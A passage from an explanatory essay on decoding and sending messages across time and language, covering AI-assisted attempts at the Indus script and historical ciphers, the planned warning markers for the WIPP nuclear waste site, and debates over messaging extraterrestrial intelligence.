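Raj assumed that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals contain names and titles. According to National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026), Claude guessed what each sign depicted, such as a fish, and translated the word into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. It then compared proper names from each language with the seals, and the Tamil names fitted best. As a control, Raj scrambled the signs on the seals and tested each language again. He claims to have deciphered 150 signs, which make up 86 per cent of the legible ones.

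Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, then ran Japanese through the same code and found that it could also "read" a seal in Japanese. Hardly anyone would suggest that the Indus people spoke Japanese, so the method can produce readings in the wrong language. Garlapati concluded that nobody had deciphered the script.

Raj's control could not have revealed this problem. Scrambling a seal destroys the order of its signs, so a method that does better on real seals than on scrambled ones has detected something about their order. Raj thinks each seal has an opener, a middle, a count and a closer, but a pattern like that could exist in any language, or in a system of trade marks. The Japanese test does check the choice of language, but one seal isn't enough to refute the whole claim, since Tamil might still fit the full collection better. Someone would have to score many unrelated languages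 on all the seals to see whether Tamil stood out.

Shannon's formula can be used to estimate roughly how many seals a reader would need. If each of the 150 signs could stand for any of 1,000 words, the key would have about 1,500 bits. Determining it would take 300 seals of five signs each if every sign carried one bit of redundancy, or 3,000 seals if every sign carried a tenth of a bit. Nobody knows the real redundancy, but names are harder to predict than ordinary sentences, which suggests it is low. The reader would need still more seals if a sign's meaning could change from one seal to the next.

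Raj's reading also conflicts with an earlier one. *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script* (2024), by a researcher who writes as yajnadevam, cites Shannon, treats the inscriptions as a large cryptogram, and reads them as grammatically correct post-Vedic Sanskrit. Scholars date that stage of the language to more than a thousand years after the seals. ThePrint reports that yajnadevam uses his reading to challenge the usual date for the arrival of Sanskrit. Raj concluded that Sanskrit fits the seals worse than Tamil, so at least one of the two readings must be wrong.

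By 4 December 2026, Raj's critics had reported that his code failed their tests. Rajesh Rao, one of the first researchers to apply AI to the script, told National Geographic that people shouldn't dismiss new methods out of hand, but that such methods need rigour and peer review.

### What AI systems can now decode

AI has been far more successful with historical ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ones, says in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) that people using AI have cracked most of them since mid-September. One was an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, with two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an image of the letter and one prompt, and the model solved it in six hours.

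In Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, Church said that a wrong key had essentially no chance of producing a coherent text that also fitted the history. Shannon's reasoning supports him for a letter of that length with a consistent key.

Evidence from outside the text supports another solution. German forces in the First World War used a cipher called ADFGVX, which replaces each letter of a message with two of the letters A, D, F, G, V and X, according to the original letter's place in a table. The table depends on a keyword, as prinz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*. Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) reports that the model decoded a radio message with a historical keyword, then matched the message's contents to naval records from 1918.

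Older models can handle simpler ciphers. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o to transcribe and decipher historical postcards, most of which used simple substitution ciphers, and solved several typical examples.

A proposed solution to a cipher in a book of 1652 shows how exceptions can weaken a reading. The solution requires a shift of one page from position 159 onwards. Readers commenting on Schneier's (2026) post, *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, wondered whether the AI had worked from an 1834 reprint. A commenter later reported that Glasgow's copy of the original has no missing or duplicated page to explain the shift. There may be some other cause, but until someone finds it, the shift is an extra choice that helps the solution fit.

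Some coded messages don't contain enough information to be fully decoded without the key. In 1670 William Perwich sent a coded letter from the court of Louis XIV, and Feedbagel's *17th-Century Diplomatic Cipher Letter Successfully Decrypted After 350 Years* reports that codebreakers have solved it twice. Languagehat's *Perwich letter deciphered* describes how one team noticed eight Qs, six near the right-hand margin, and realised that Perwich had probably filled out his lines with meaningless letters. But he had also replaced names and places with numbers, using two different numbers for each. The team couldn't decode these numbers without the key, though the historical context suggests what some of them mean. Tomokiyo similarly expects the hardest ciphers on his list to remain unsolved for years, because there is less relevant data about them.

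These successes are weak evidence that readers could decode a message without sharing a language with its sender. The letters and radio message were in English, French or German, so the models only had to find the key. For Linear A and the Indus script, AI has made it easier to produce and test readings, including wrong ones.

### Could a stronger reader manage with less?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, thinks people greatly overestimate how much data a very intelligent reader would need. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), a much cleverer humanity receives a slow series of images encoded in the brightness of stars and deduces a great deal about the senders' physics from the first few. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

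This is consistent with Shannon. One bit can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how plausible they are, and people usually learn far less than that from each bit they receive. The unicity distance assumes a reader who can try every key, so a more intelligent reader would get closer to that limit but not below it. Three frames of video are also a lot of data compared with a cipher key. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up about 7.4 million bits, while the key to a substitution cipher takes up about 88.

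However, even a very intelligent reader can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same data. For a falling apple, the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ by about a billionth, far too little to change a pixel. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying relativity might not be the reader's preferred hypothesis. Similarly, no reader could choose between the eight interpretations of the compass corpus. The extreme case is the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is random and as long as the message. Every possible text of that length fits the ciphertext, so extra intelligence doesn't help.

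A stronger reader has an advantage if it can predict what the sender would write, because the text is then more redundant to that reader and the unicity distance is shorter. Someone who could predict English so well that each letter carried only one bit would need 24 letters to solve the substitution cipher, instead of 28. The distance can't fall below about 19 letters, because even perfectly predictable text has only 4.7 bits of redundancy per letter. But a brilliant alien who knew nothing about human life might recognise only half a bit of redundancy per letter, and would need 177 letters.

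Physics suits Yudkowsky's argument because its laws are short and the reader can observe their effects outside the message. But a sender's symbol for "danger" is arbitrary, so even a very capable reader can learn its meaning only from the message.

### A test protocol

Before sending a message, its designer could test it as follows:

1. Write down what a reader should understand, and how to score it, before anyone sees the message. Ask readers an open question first, such as what they think the message is about. Questions like Heller's should come later, because they reveal part of the answer.
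2. Give the message to naive readers who work alone and have different training from the designer. If 20 out of 20 succeed, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 86 per cent of similar readers would. AI systems can take part too, but the symbols should be new, so that the systems can't rely on a published primer. If many readers get stuck at the same step, that part of the lesson needs more examples.
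3. Give some readers damaged copies. Remove a different amount from the beginning of each, leave gaps of about 2 per cent, and invert between 1 and 10 per cent of the bits. Record when readers give up and when they start making mistakes without noticing. The unnoticed mistakes are more dangerous, especially if the message is a warning.
4. Give other readers a scrambled control, with the symbols in each statement in random order, and don't tell them which version they have. The symbols will be as common as before, but the statements will no longer mean anything. If these readers also report detailed meanings, readings of the real message are weak evidence that it works.
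5. Pay a separate team to find rival readings that fit the whole message. Keep back a section, as the Pylos tablet happened to be for Ventris, and see which readings make sense of it without new exceptions. If a rival does nearly as well as the intended reading, add lines that only the intended reading fits, then test the new version on people who haven't seen the old one.

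## Warnings meant to last ten thousand years

Tests like these can show whether readers understand a message, but a warning also has to affect what they do. The most thoroughly planned warning is for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), the radioactive waste store in New Mexico for which Sandia convened its thirteen specialists. The US Department of Energy has been putting waste there since 1999, in a bed of salt 655 metres underground. According to EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022), the waste is mostly things like clothing, tools, rags and sludge contaminated with small amounts of plutonium. The salt creeps slowly and will eventually close around the waste. Trauth and colleagues report that the radioactive material could credibly escape only if people drill or dig into it.

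The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates the site, issued the relevant rules in 1985. They limit how much radioactivity may escape over 10,000 years and require the most permanent markers and records practicable, but they don't require the markers to work for that whole time. EPA's *CARD No. 43 Passive Institutional Controls* (1998) explains that nobody can predict changes in language, technology and politics over thousands of years. The Department of Energy is more optimistic in its public summary, *How Will Future Generations Be Warned?*, where it expects the design to communicate for the full 10,000 years.

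The rules cover only accidental intrusion. If a driller understands the warning and drills anyway, the intrusion counts as deliberate, and the Department doesn't have to plan for it.

### Who might dig there

Before anyone designed a marker, Sandia asked a separate panel who might disturb the waste and why. Its members came from fields such as history, economics, climatology and demography, and worked in four teams. The Southwest Team, which included the physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford, published its study as *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude?* (1991). It considered futures in which technology rose steadily, declined steadily or fluctuated, with or without the United States in control of the area. The team associated decline and fluctuation with ordinary drilling, and steady growth with deep strip mining or methods that don't exist yet.

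The Boston Team thought people would stop drilling for oil and minerals there within 300 years of closure, because they would have used up the resources or moved on to other fuels. It also considered archaeological digs, wells for injecting other waste, and people reopening the store to add more waste. One of the two Washington teams suggested that engineers might run a deep tunnel between cities through the site.

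The warning therefore has to work for very different readers. An oil crew wants what is underground and has no interest in the marker, while an archaeologist may come to the site because of the marker.

### Two teams and two designs

The thirteen specialists worked as Team A and Team B. Trauth and colleagues list the principles the two teams agreed on: mark the site, tell the truth, use several kinds of marker and several means of communication, offer information at several levels of complexity, build with materials of little value, and keep an international record of all such sites.

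The levels of complexity come from the anthropologist David Givens, a member of Team B, who had proposed four of them in 1982. Team A added another, and the Department's later plan also has five:

| Level | What the reader should learn | Where the Department would put it |
|---|---|---|
| I | People made something here | The physical form of every marker |
| II | It is dangerous, so don't dig or drill | Stone monuments and small buried markers |
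| III | Basic facts about the site and the waste | Stone monuments |
| IV | Detailed explanations, maps and diagrams | An information centre and two buried rooms |
| V | The full technical records | Archives elsewhere |

Someone who can't follow the diagrams can still use the simpler levels, but partial understanding is riskier at WIPP than in a message sent to the stars. Astronomers who decoded only the arithmetic in the Cosmic Call would still have learned something, without any harm. A visitor to WIPP who understands only Level I knows just that people once went to great trouble there, and may dig to find out why.

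Team A tried to solve this by making the place itself unpleasant. The team believed all humans react to certain surroundings in much the same way. Its "Menacing Earthworks" are huge, jagged banks of earth radiating from an open square with nothing at its centre. Among other designs, it also considered the Landscape of Thorns, a field of concrete spikes 15 metres high that appears in a U.S. Department of Energy fact sheet.

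Inside the square, curved concrete walls would shelter granite slabs with the written warnings. Rooms under the four corner banks would hold the most detailed information, and erosion would gradually uncover these rooms. Each entrance would be wide enough for a person but too narrow for anyone to carry out a whole slab.

Team B wanted a purely functional site and planned to draw visitors towards the information, which would be in a granite structure at the centre. The team would surround this structure with tall stones that drifting sand wouldn't bury and low, wide stones that would be hard to topple. The number of stones would be a power of two, to make the pattern easier to reconstruct if some disappeared. The team would also bury inscribed capsules, perhaps with pieces of wood so that finders could radiocarbon-date the site.

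Both teams relied heavily on writing. Team A chose Navajo and the six official languages of the United Nations, and left space for another so that a society that could read one of the seven could add its own translation, creating a new Rosetta Stone for later readers. Team B's suggestions included Latin, Hebrew, Hopi and Mescalero Apache. Team B also gave pictures a prominent role. Team A was wary of them because people recognise the animals in cave paintings without knowing what the painters meant.

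The Department based its 1996 plan on these recommendations but simplified the layout. A rectangular bank of earth and salt, 10 metres high, would surround the area above the waste. Sixteen granite monuments would stand just inside it, and another 32 would mark the edge of the 41 square kilometres of restricted land. Thousands of small markers of granite, aluminium oxide and fired clay would be buried up to 1.8 metres deep, close enough together for a crew preparing a drilling site to dig up several. EPA agreed with the Department that the Menacing Earthworks would be much harder to build and probably less effective.

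### Stones that last and nobody wants

To estimate how long each part would last, the Department looked for ancient objects that resembled it. Trauth, Guzowski and colleagues (1996), in *Effectiveness of Passive Institutional Controls in Reducing Inadvertent Human Intrusion*, describe the comparisons, and EPA's review gives the resulting minimum lifetimes:

| Part of the plan | Ancient comparisons | Expected to last at least |
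|---|---|---|
| Earth bank | Stonehenge, Serpent Mound in Ohio | 5,000 years |
| Granite monuments | Stonehenge, the Behistun inscription in Iran | 4,000 years |
| Information centre | The Acropolis, Australian rock art | 2,400 years |
| Buried rooms | Newgrange in Ireland, the Egyptian pyramids | 4,500 years |
| Small buried markers | The Code of Hammurabi, Mesopotamian clay tablets | 3,700 years |

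None of these minimums reaches 10,000 years, though the Department thought the markers would probably last that long. The comparisons also include only monuments that survived. Stonehenge shows that a stone monument can last for over 4,000 years, but nobody knows how many others people built at the time and later broke up to build walls.

The stone with Hammurabi's laws is still legible after some 3,700 years, but an invading king carried it from Mesopotamia to Susa, in what is now Iran, where archaeologists found it in 1901. Moving a stone doesn't change the meaning of the laws on it, but it would make a warning not to dig "here" useless or even harmful.

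This is why the panel wanted materials of little value, in pieces too big to carry off. Team A also recommended irregular blocks, which are awkward to build with. The Department had cheap materials for the bank, including the salt dug out to make the store. But it also planned to bury metre-long permanent magnets so that aircraft could detect the site, and future scavengers might well want those.

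The Department's granite monuments would each consist of two pieces, weighing roughly 36 and 59 tonnes. Two quarries told EPA that these would be difficult to make and that a five-piece design would be more feasible. The Department estimated that the whole system would cost $75 million, but EPA concluded that this was probably too low, because it calculated $68 million for the bank and the 48 monuments alone. *Re-evaluation of Waste Isolation Pilot Plant's Passive Institutional Controls Program* (Patterson, Klein and Toothman, 2017) later reported that the Department couldn't use granite at all, because supplies are limited and it is in demand for other uses.

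### The experts' odds

Trauth and colleagues asked both teams how likely their own markers were to survive, and how likely different intruders were to interpret the surviving messages correctly. Team B agreed on a single set of figures. The table shows some of them for people exploring for minerals, and the last column multiplies the two probabilities:

| Years after closure | Level of technology | Markers survive | Explorers understand them, if they survive | Both |
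|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Like today's | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 2,000 | Like today's | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| 10,000 | Higher | 85% | 99% | 84% |
| 10,000 | Like today's | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| 10,000 | Lower | 40% | 30% | 12% |

Members of Team A answered individually and disagreed widely. For a society 10,000 years in the future with less technology than today's, their combined figures range from less than 1 per cent (the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan) to 40 per cent (the architect Michael Brill). The experts generally expected archaeologists and other scientists to do better than drillers, because scientists would know where to look for more information.

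Some societies with little technology could reach the waste. Salt-makers in Sichuan used bamboo and muscle power to drill a well about 1,000 metres deep in 1835.

Sandia planned to combine these estimates with the earlier panel's intrusion rates to predict how much radioactivity would escape. EPA's rules allowed the Department to assume that markers and records would lower the rate of intrusion, but for no more than about 700 years after closure. EPA reports that some members of an advisory committee thought any such reduction should cover only a small fraction of the 10,000 years.

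The Department based its claim on the work of its 1996 task force rather than on the panel's figures. The task force considered how the whole system of markers, records and land controls might fail, and decided that the only plausible failure was a crew drilling in the wrong place by mistake. It found five such mistakes among about 429,000 wells in the wider region, a rate of roughly 0.001 per cent. It raised this to 1 per cent to allow for anything it had missed. The Department then asked EPA to treat the system as 99 per cent effective from year 100 to year 700.

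The panel's estimates imply that at year 500, with today's technology, the markers would fail to inform mineral explorers 19 per cent of the time (Team B) or 7 to 24 per cent of the time (members of Team A). These figures cover different designs and leave out land controls, so they don't refute the Department's claim, but they do make a 1 per cent failure rate look very confident.

EPA concluded that the claim didn't reasonably account for the uncertainties. For example, the Department had ruled out the possibility that drillers wouldn't understand the warnings by assuming that the drilling industry would still read present-day English. EPA pointed out that only specialists can now read *Beowulf*, which is about 1,000 years old, in the original. It thought a puzzled worker would probably tell a manager, who would find an expert, but it didn't consider this certain.

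The task force had also overlooked mistakes by officials. An independent group that monitored the site found that important Department documents had missed or dealt inconsistently with two active leases and a gas well on the restricted land. In 1978 the Department bought a nearby lease to prevent drilling, but someone drilled a well there in 1996, even though less than 20 years had passed and the people involved spoke the same language.

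### Understood but not believed

Sandia had also asked the teams how likely people were to act on a warning they understood. Neither team gave a figure. Team A thought that "if the message is understood, our job is completed", because anyone who went ahead would then be doing so on purpose. Team B said it couldn't guarantee that any message would deter people, even if they interpreted it correctly.

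A full estimate of the markers' effectiveness would be the product of four probabilities: that the markers survive, that readers understand them, that readers believe them, and that readers then stay away. Team B's estimate of 48 per cent, for a society with today's technology 10,000 years from now, covers the first two. If only half the people who understood the warning believed it and stayed away, the markers would stop 24 per cent of would-be intruders.

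Readers who know about past warnings have good reason to suspect a bluff. Some Egyptian tombs carried warnings to intruders, but robbers emptied many of them anyway. The coffin of Eshmunazar II, who ruled Sidon about 2,500 years ago, is inscribed with a curse on anyone who opens it and a claim that there is nothing inside worth looking for. Diggers found it in 1855, scholars soon translated the text, and the coffin is now in the Louvre.

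Team A drafted an opening for the WIPP message that runs into the same difficulty. It begins "This place is not a place of honor" and then denies that anything valuable is there. These statements are true, but Eshmunazar's inscription contains much the same denial, so they are unlikely to persuade a suspicious reader.

Some old warnings work. In the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, a stone put up after a 1933 tsunami carries a warning not to build below it. The villagers obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their homes. But they could read the language and knew that tsunamis were real, and some had living relatives who remembered the last one. Readers of the WIPP markers may never have heard of radiation, and if they drill into the waste, they might not fall ill until years later.

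The panel's Team B sensibly insisted on honesty, partly because readers who caught one false statement might reject the rest. For the same reason, it wanted to mark only the area directly above the waste. If people drilled inside a larger marked area and found nothing unusual, they might stop trusting the markers. The Department's plan goes against this advice. Its outer monuments warn against drilling anywhere within 41 square kilometres, but the bank encloses only about half a square kilometre, so around 99 per cent of holes drilled at random inside the outer monuments would miss the area above the waste.

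Information that readers can check should help more than a denial. Team B proposed a model of the ground, with real samples of each layer of rock in the right order and to scale. A drilling crew could compare it with the rock from the first few hundred metres of a borehole, long before reaching the waste. If the layers matched, the crew would have some reason to trust the model about what lay below.

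Team B also pointed out that drilling deep enough to reach WIPP takes planning, so the people in charge would have time to consider a warning. This is a fair reply, but it holds only if they would lose more by drilling than by giving up. A company that thought the warning was probably false and expected to find a fortune in oil might take the risk.

### Leaving the site unmarked

Two of the four teams on the earlier panel recommended no markers, to avoid attracting curious visitors. Team B replied that companies were already mining and drilling for oil in the area and would come with or without a marker.

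Both sides have a point, because they had different intruders in mind. A marker can only help with an oil crew that was coming anyway, but it might attract an archaeologist who would otherwise never have come. The case for marking is therefore strongest in the first few centuries, when people may still want the oil and are most likely to understand the warning. Later, the monuments might attract more people than they deter. This is less dangerous than it sounds, because a treasure hunter with a shovel would find clay tablets or a buried room full of explanations but couldn't get anywhere near the waste.

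The small buried markers could also work without the monuments. Nothing would be visible from a distance, but a crew that began clearing the ground would still come across the warning. However, if the crew missed the markers or couldn't read them, nothing else at the site would make them stop.

### Priests and archives

In 1984 the semiotician Thomas Sebeok, working on an earlier US study of the problem, proposed relying on people instead of stone markers. He recommended a relay in which people in each age would rewrite the warnings in language the next age could understand. A small group of experts, which he called an "atomic priesthood", would choose its own successors and keep the true explanation. Everyone else would learn rituals and legends that made them afraid of the place.

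The relay would solve the language problem, because it replaces a single message across 10,000 years with many across shorter spans, between people who can talk to each other. But it has to succeed every time. If the priests passed on the knowledge once a century, with a 99 per cent chance of success each time, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Later generations might recover some of the lost knowledge from old documents, but only if the priests had left any.

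The legends are the weaker part of the proposal. They would be deliberately false, which goes against the Sandia panel's principle of honesty, and anyone who stopped believing in the curse would have no other reason to stay away. If only one group knew the truth about a forbidden place, it would also have power over everyone else and might use that power for its own purposes.

The Department planned to spread the knowledge openly by sending records on durable paper to many archives and to the offices that handle land and drilling rights. Its task force cited the Vatican's archives, which have kept documents for 1,100 years, and fragments of papyrus about 5,000 years old. It expected distant archives to deter few people at first but to matter more as the records near the site decayed or went missing.

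Archives can hold far more information than a monument, and archivists can copy and translate the documents. But a record only protects the site if someone consults it before drilling, and the lease the Department bought in 1978 shows how easily that can go wrong. Archives and markers work best together, since a strange stone marker gives people a reason to look for the records.

### The plans in 2026

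WIPP still has no permanent markers. The 1996 plan called for testing the messages between 2018 and 2023 and building the markers between 2090 and 2093. The Department paused the programme after 2004, when money ran short and it wanted to take account of international work on the subject. Patterson and colleagues wrote that by 2017 it hadn't decided on the words or pictures, so it had nothing to test. They also found little progress on the records in twelve years, although they saw no reason to delay that work.

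Under the conditions of EPA's approval, the Department can wait until its last application before closure to submit its marker plan and schedule. That may be a long way off, because the store is growing. EPA approved two more areas for waste in July 2025, according to its *WIPP News*. But Patterson and colleagues warn that an unforeseen event could force the site to close early. In 2014 an accidental release of radioactive material contaminated part of the store, and the Department took in no more waste for nearly three years. If such an event closed the site permanently, the Department would have to choose markers without having tested them.

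The Department has also changed its mind about the tone. It now agrees with the Nuclear Energy Agency, an international body, that the message should state facts and let future generations make their own decisions. This would rule out "not a place of honor". Facts are easier to check than feelings, which should make the warning more credible, but they are harder to convey without a shared language, since a face or jagged earthwork cannot express the word "plutonium".

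The agency's project on preserving records, knowledge and memory began by studying how to keep records and agreeing on common terms, then moved on to markers. Its 2019 final report recommends combining many methods, including a short file of key information that people can distribute widely.

Finland and Sweden have gone further with disposal itself. The Finnish government licensed a permanent store for spent nuclear fuel on 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the company Posiva will seal the fuel in iron and copper canisters and place them 400 to 450 metres down in bedrock. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026*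 (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected start of operations, though Posiva hasn't given a date. The same article reports that Sweden broke ground on its own store, at Forsmark, in January 2025.

The Finnish store will stay open until the 2120s, so for about a century its operators can pass on what they know in person. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the state will take responsibility for the fuel after closure, and that Posiva must keep the essential data available for it. The article mentions no requirement for a marker.

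## Deciding whether to send a message at all

Critics of METI worry about attracting unwanted visitors, as did the experts who wanted to leave the nuclear waste site unmarked, but METI's critics know even less about who might come. Such objections date back to the first message. The Nobel laureate Martin Ryle called for a ban after the Arecibo transmission of 1974, according to *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* by Aleksandr Zaitsev, the Russian astronomer who sent the 1999 Cosmic Call.

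### Arguments over sending

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known warning against sending a message. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (Billingham and Benford, 2011) sets out his reasoning and adds to it. Humans have only recently acquired radio, so a civilisation that picked up our signal would probably be far older and might have powers we can't imagine. It might be kind, but Hawking pointed to what happened to the peoples of the Caribbean after Columbus arrived.

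David Brin, an astrophysicist and science-fiction writer, objects most to the lack of consent, because a few people with a transmitter would be taking a risk on behalf of everyone. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) quotes opponents who call this "reckless endangerment of all mankind". Billingham and Benford want a moratorium until international meetings reach a consensus. They compare METI with bringing material back from space, where nobody can rule out infection, and note that NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 crew.

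But that quarantine ended after three weeks because the astronauts stayed healthy. A moratorium on METI has no such natural end, because delegates who agree on a policy still can't find out what aliens are like. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) argues that no procedure at all can determine whether contact would do more good than harm. It leaves three options: assume harm and stay silent, assume benefit and send, or both listen and send until one succeeds. The third option isn't neutral, because a society can end its silence later but can't recall a signal.

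Zaitsev's main argument for sending is that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, no search can succeed. He is right that somebody has to send, but that doesn't mean we should. Older civilisations would presumably have less to fear, but no civilisation knows how it compares with the others, so all of them might wait for someone older.

Vakoch treats sending as an experiment to find out whether a deliberate signal prompts a reply. He hopes it will help explain the Great Silence, the absence so far of any signal from elsewhere. Opponents answer that the silence means little yet. Billingham and Benford cite an estimate that searches have covered the equivalent of 1.6 cups of water out of all the world's oceans. The experiment is also slow, since a reply to the message Vakoch's group sent in 2017 can't arrive before about 2042.

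### How visible Earth already is

The defenders' other main argument is that it is too late to hide. Vakoch and Shostak hold that any civilisation somewhat more advanced than ours could detect our stray radio signals, known as leakage. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* claims that an advanced civilisation within 100 light years could pick up our television. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) describes a version that doesn't depend on radio, in which the spectrum of sunlight reflected from Earth reveals that the planet has life.

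Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away a copy of present-day Earth could detect the real one. For radio, they assumed an hour of listening with the 197 dishes planned for the South African part of the Square Kilometre Array (SKA). Effective power in the table is the power a transmitter would need to look as bright as the real one if it radiated equally in all directions.

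| Signal | Effective power | Detectable from |
|---|---|---|
| Arecibo's planetary radar | 20 trillion watts | 12,000 light years |
| Deep Space Network, which sends commands to spacecraft | 965 million watts | 65 light years |
| Mobile-phone networks | 4 billion watts | 4 light years |
| A Voyager spacecraft | 1.3 million watts | 1 light year |

Mobile phones have more effective power than the Deep Space Network, but they are harder to detect from a distance because they spread that power over a wide band of frequencies. Their signals would become undetectable just short of the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. Range grows with the square root of the receiver's collecting area, so detecting the phones from 100 light years would take about 625 times as much area. The claim about leakage is therefore false for a civilisation like ours, though it may be true for one that has built enormous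 receivers.

The figure for the Deep Space Network's directed beams looks too low. Billingham and Benford's formula gives a dish of that size an effective power of about 500 billion watts, which would put the range well over 1,000 light years. However, such beams cover only a tiny part of the sky at any moment, and radar pulses from 1974 have travelled only 52 light years. A METI sender, by contrast, chooses a target that looks inhabited and can keep the beam on it.

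The argument that reflected sunlight already exposes Earth depends on what a hostile civilisation would be looking for. If it attacked every living planet, Earth would have been in danger for hundreds of millions of years, and a message would add little risk. If it cared only about technological rivals, a message would reveal our technology, which the oxygen in the air does not.

Being detected is also different from being understood. The 1999 Cosmic Call went to stars between 32 and 70 light years away. Billingham and Benford calculated how far its slower, scientific part would reach:

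| Receiver | Can read the bits from | Can detect the energy from |
|---|---|---|
| A dish like the one that sent it | 3 light years | 108 light years |
| An array on the scale of the SKA | 19 light years | 648 light years |

At the longer distances, the receiver can detect the energy only by adding up the signal over four hours, which blurs the ones and zeros together. Recipients with either instrument would learn that something had happened near the Sun but couldn't read the message. The Arecibo message has the same problem. By Sheikh and colleagues' method, their receiver could distinguish its bits from only about 150 light years away, and the target was 25,000 light years away. These transmissions therefore carried some of the risk that critics fear, though they had little chance of achieving the communication supporters want.

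A stronger transmitter would be expensive. Billingham and Benford estimated that a beacon with a range of 1,000 light years would cost $1.2 billion if it sent short pulses and $6.8 billion if it transmitted continuously. They also estimated that the Square Kilometre Array (SKA) could search the whole galaxy for other civilizations' beacons for about $2 billion. Listening is therefore better value, provided another civilization has built a beacon.

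### Rules for senders

In 1989, the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, adopted principles for handling a detection in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the Academy's SETI committee added a draft on sending communications in 1995, and that the UN's committee on outer space received both documents in 2000. The Academy shortened the principles in 2010 and began another revision in 2022.

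The clause on replies changed several times. A draft from October 2024 was stricter than the 2010 version, and one from August 2025 had softer wording. The August draft went to more than 350 people, 30 of whom sent comments. By late September, the draft again included an instruction for researchers not to reply until international consultations had finished.

That rule remains in the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. Under the declaration, the consultations should take place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, following procedures that a separate agreement will have to set out. The academy's press release (2026) describes replying as a decision that belongs to all of humanity.

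A footnote in the declaration excludes METI before a confirmed detection. An astronomer who has found a signal should therefore wait for the United Nations before replying, while someone who has found nothing can transmit to any star without breaching the declaration. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of risk. Billingham and Benford had argued in 2011 that consultation matters even more before a detection, when the sender knows nothing about the recipient. The declaration is also only guidance for researchers and cannot stop a company or an artist with access to a dish.

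*A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, by Dimitra Atri and two colleagues, deals with the quality of messages rather than permission to send them. In 2011 they proposed a protocol that would set guidelines for encoding, length, content, dependence on human culture, transmission method and frequency of repetition. They suggested that a committee draft it and that the public test it through a website, for example by having students in the United States and China try to decode one another's messages.

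Billingham and Benford made the more modest request that senders publish the power, frequency, bandwidth and bit rate of every transmission. Anyone could then calculate who might detect it. Both sides could accept this because it doesn't require them to agree about aliens.

### What senders have disclosed

The Arecibo picture showed DNA, the solar system and the size of the human population. Atri and colleagues describe how later senders added more personal material. The Teen Age Message of 2001 carried greetings in Russian and English, and music played on the theremin, an electronic instrument. A Message From Earth, sent in 2008 towards a planet of the star Gliese 581, contained 501 texts, photographs and drawings from the public, on subjects including their lives and ambitions.

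Later designs differ in how much they disclose. Vakoch's 2017 message was mostly mathematics and a description of its own radio waves. The Beacon in the Galaxy, which Jonathan Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, would include the chemistry of life, images of people, a map of the Earth, and the Sun's position relative to star clusters. It would also invite a reply.

Leaving Earth's position out of a radio message hides very little, because the recipient knows which direction the message came from. Leaving out our biology would hide more, because the recipient can't learn about DNA from the signal's direction. A sender can also say hello without describing DNA.

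### Messages for a later civilisation on Earth

A message buried on Earth avoids most of these risks. If humans died out but other animals survived, another intelligent species might evolve, and people alive today could leave it advice. In *Sending a message to the future*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) estimated that spending about $10 million on this would make extinction events not caused by AI about 1/300 less bad. If the chance of such an event were 1 in 100, the message would do as much good as cutting that chance by 1 in 30,000.

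Paul Christiano discussed leaving a message for a later civilisation with Robert Wiblin in the podcast *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). They imagined sending a text to people in 1700. It could contain lessons from history and research on how to keep the peace, but nothing that would help to build weapons. A later civilisation might find such a message at a similar stage, before it had developed the most dangerous technologies.

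The estimate has to multiply several factors together. Wiblin recalled that it assumed the message would raise the new civilisation's chance of surviving by one percentage point. For the total to reach 1/300, the other factors must multiply to about a third. The table gives two sets of values that illustrate this:

| Factor | Hopeful | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Enough animal life survives | 0.8 | 0.3 |
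| Another civilisation evolves | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| It finds the message in time and understands it | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Value of its future compared with ours | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Increase in its chance of survival | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reduction in badness | 1/300 | 1/1,700 |

Christiano's remarks support parts of both columns. He thought that if animals the size of lizards survived, they would more likely than not produce a spacefaring civilisation. He also said he would be pretty happy for the "lizards" to take our place if the alternative was nothing. But he expected that anything capable of killing every human today would probably destroy most of the Earth's ecosystem too, so the 0.8 in the first row looks too high.

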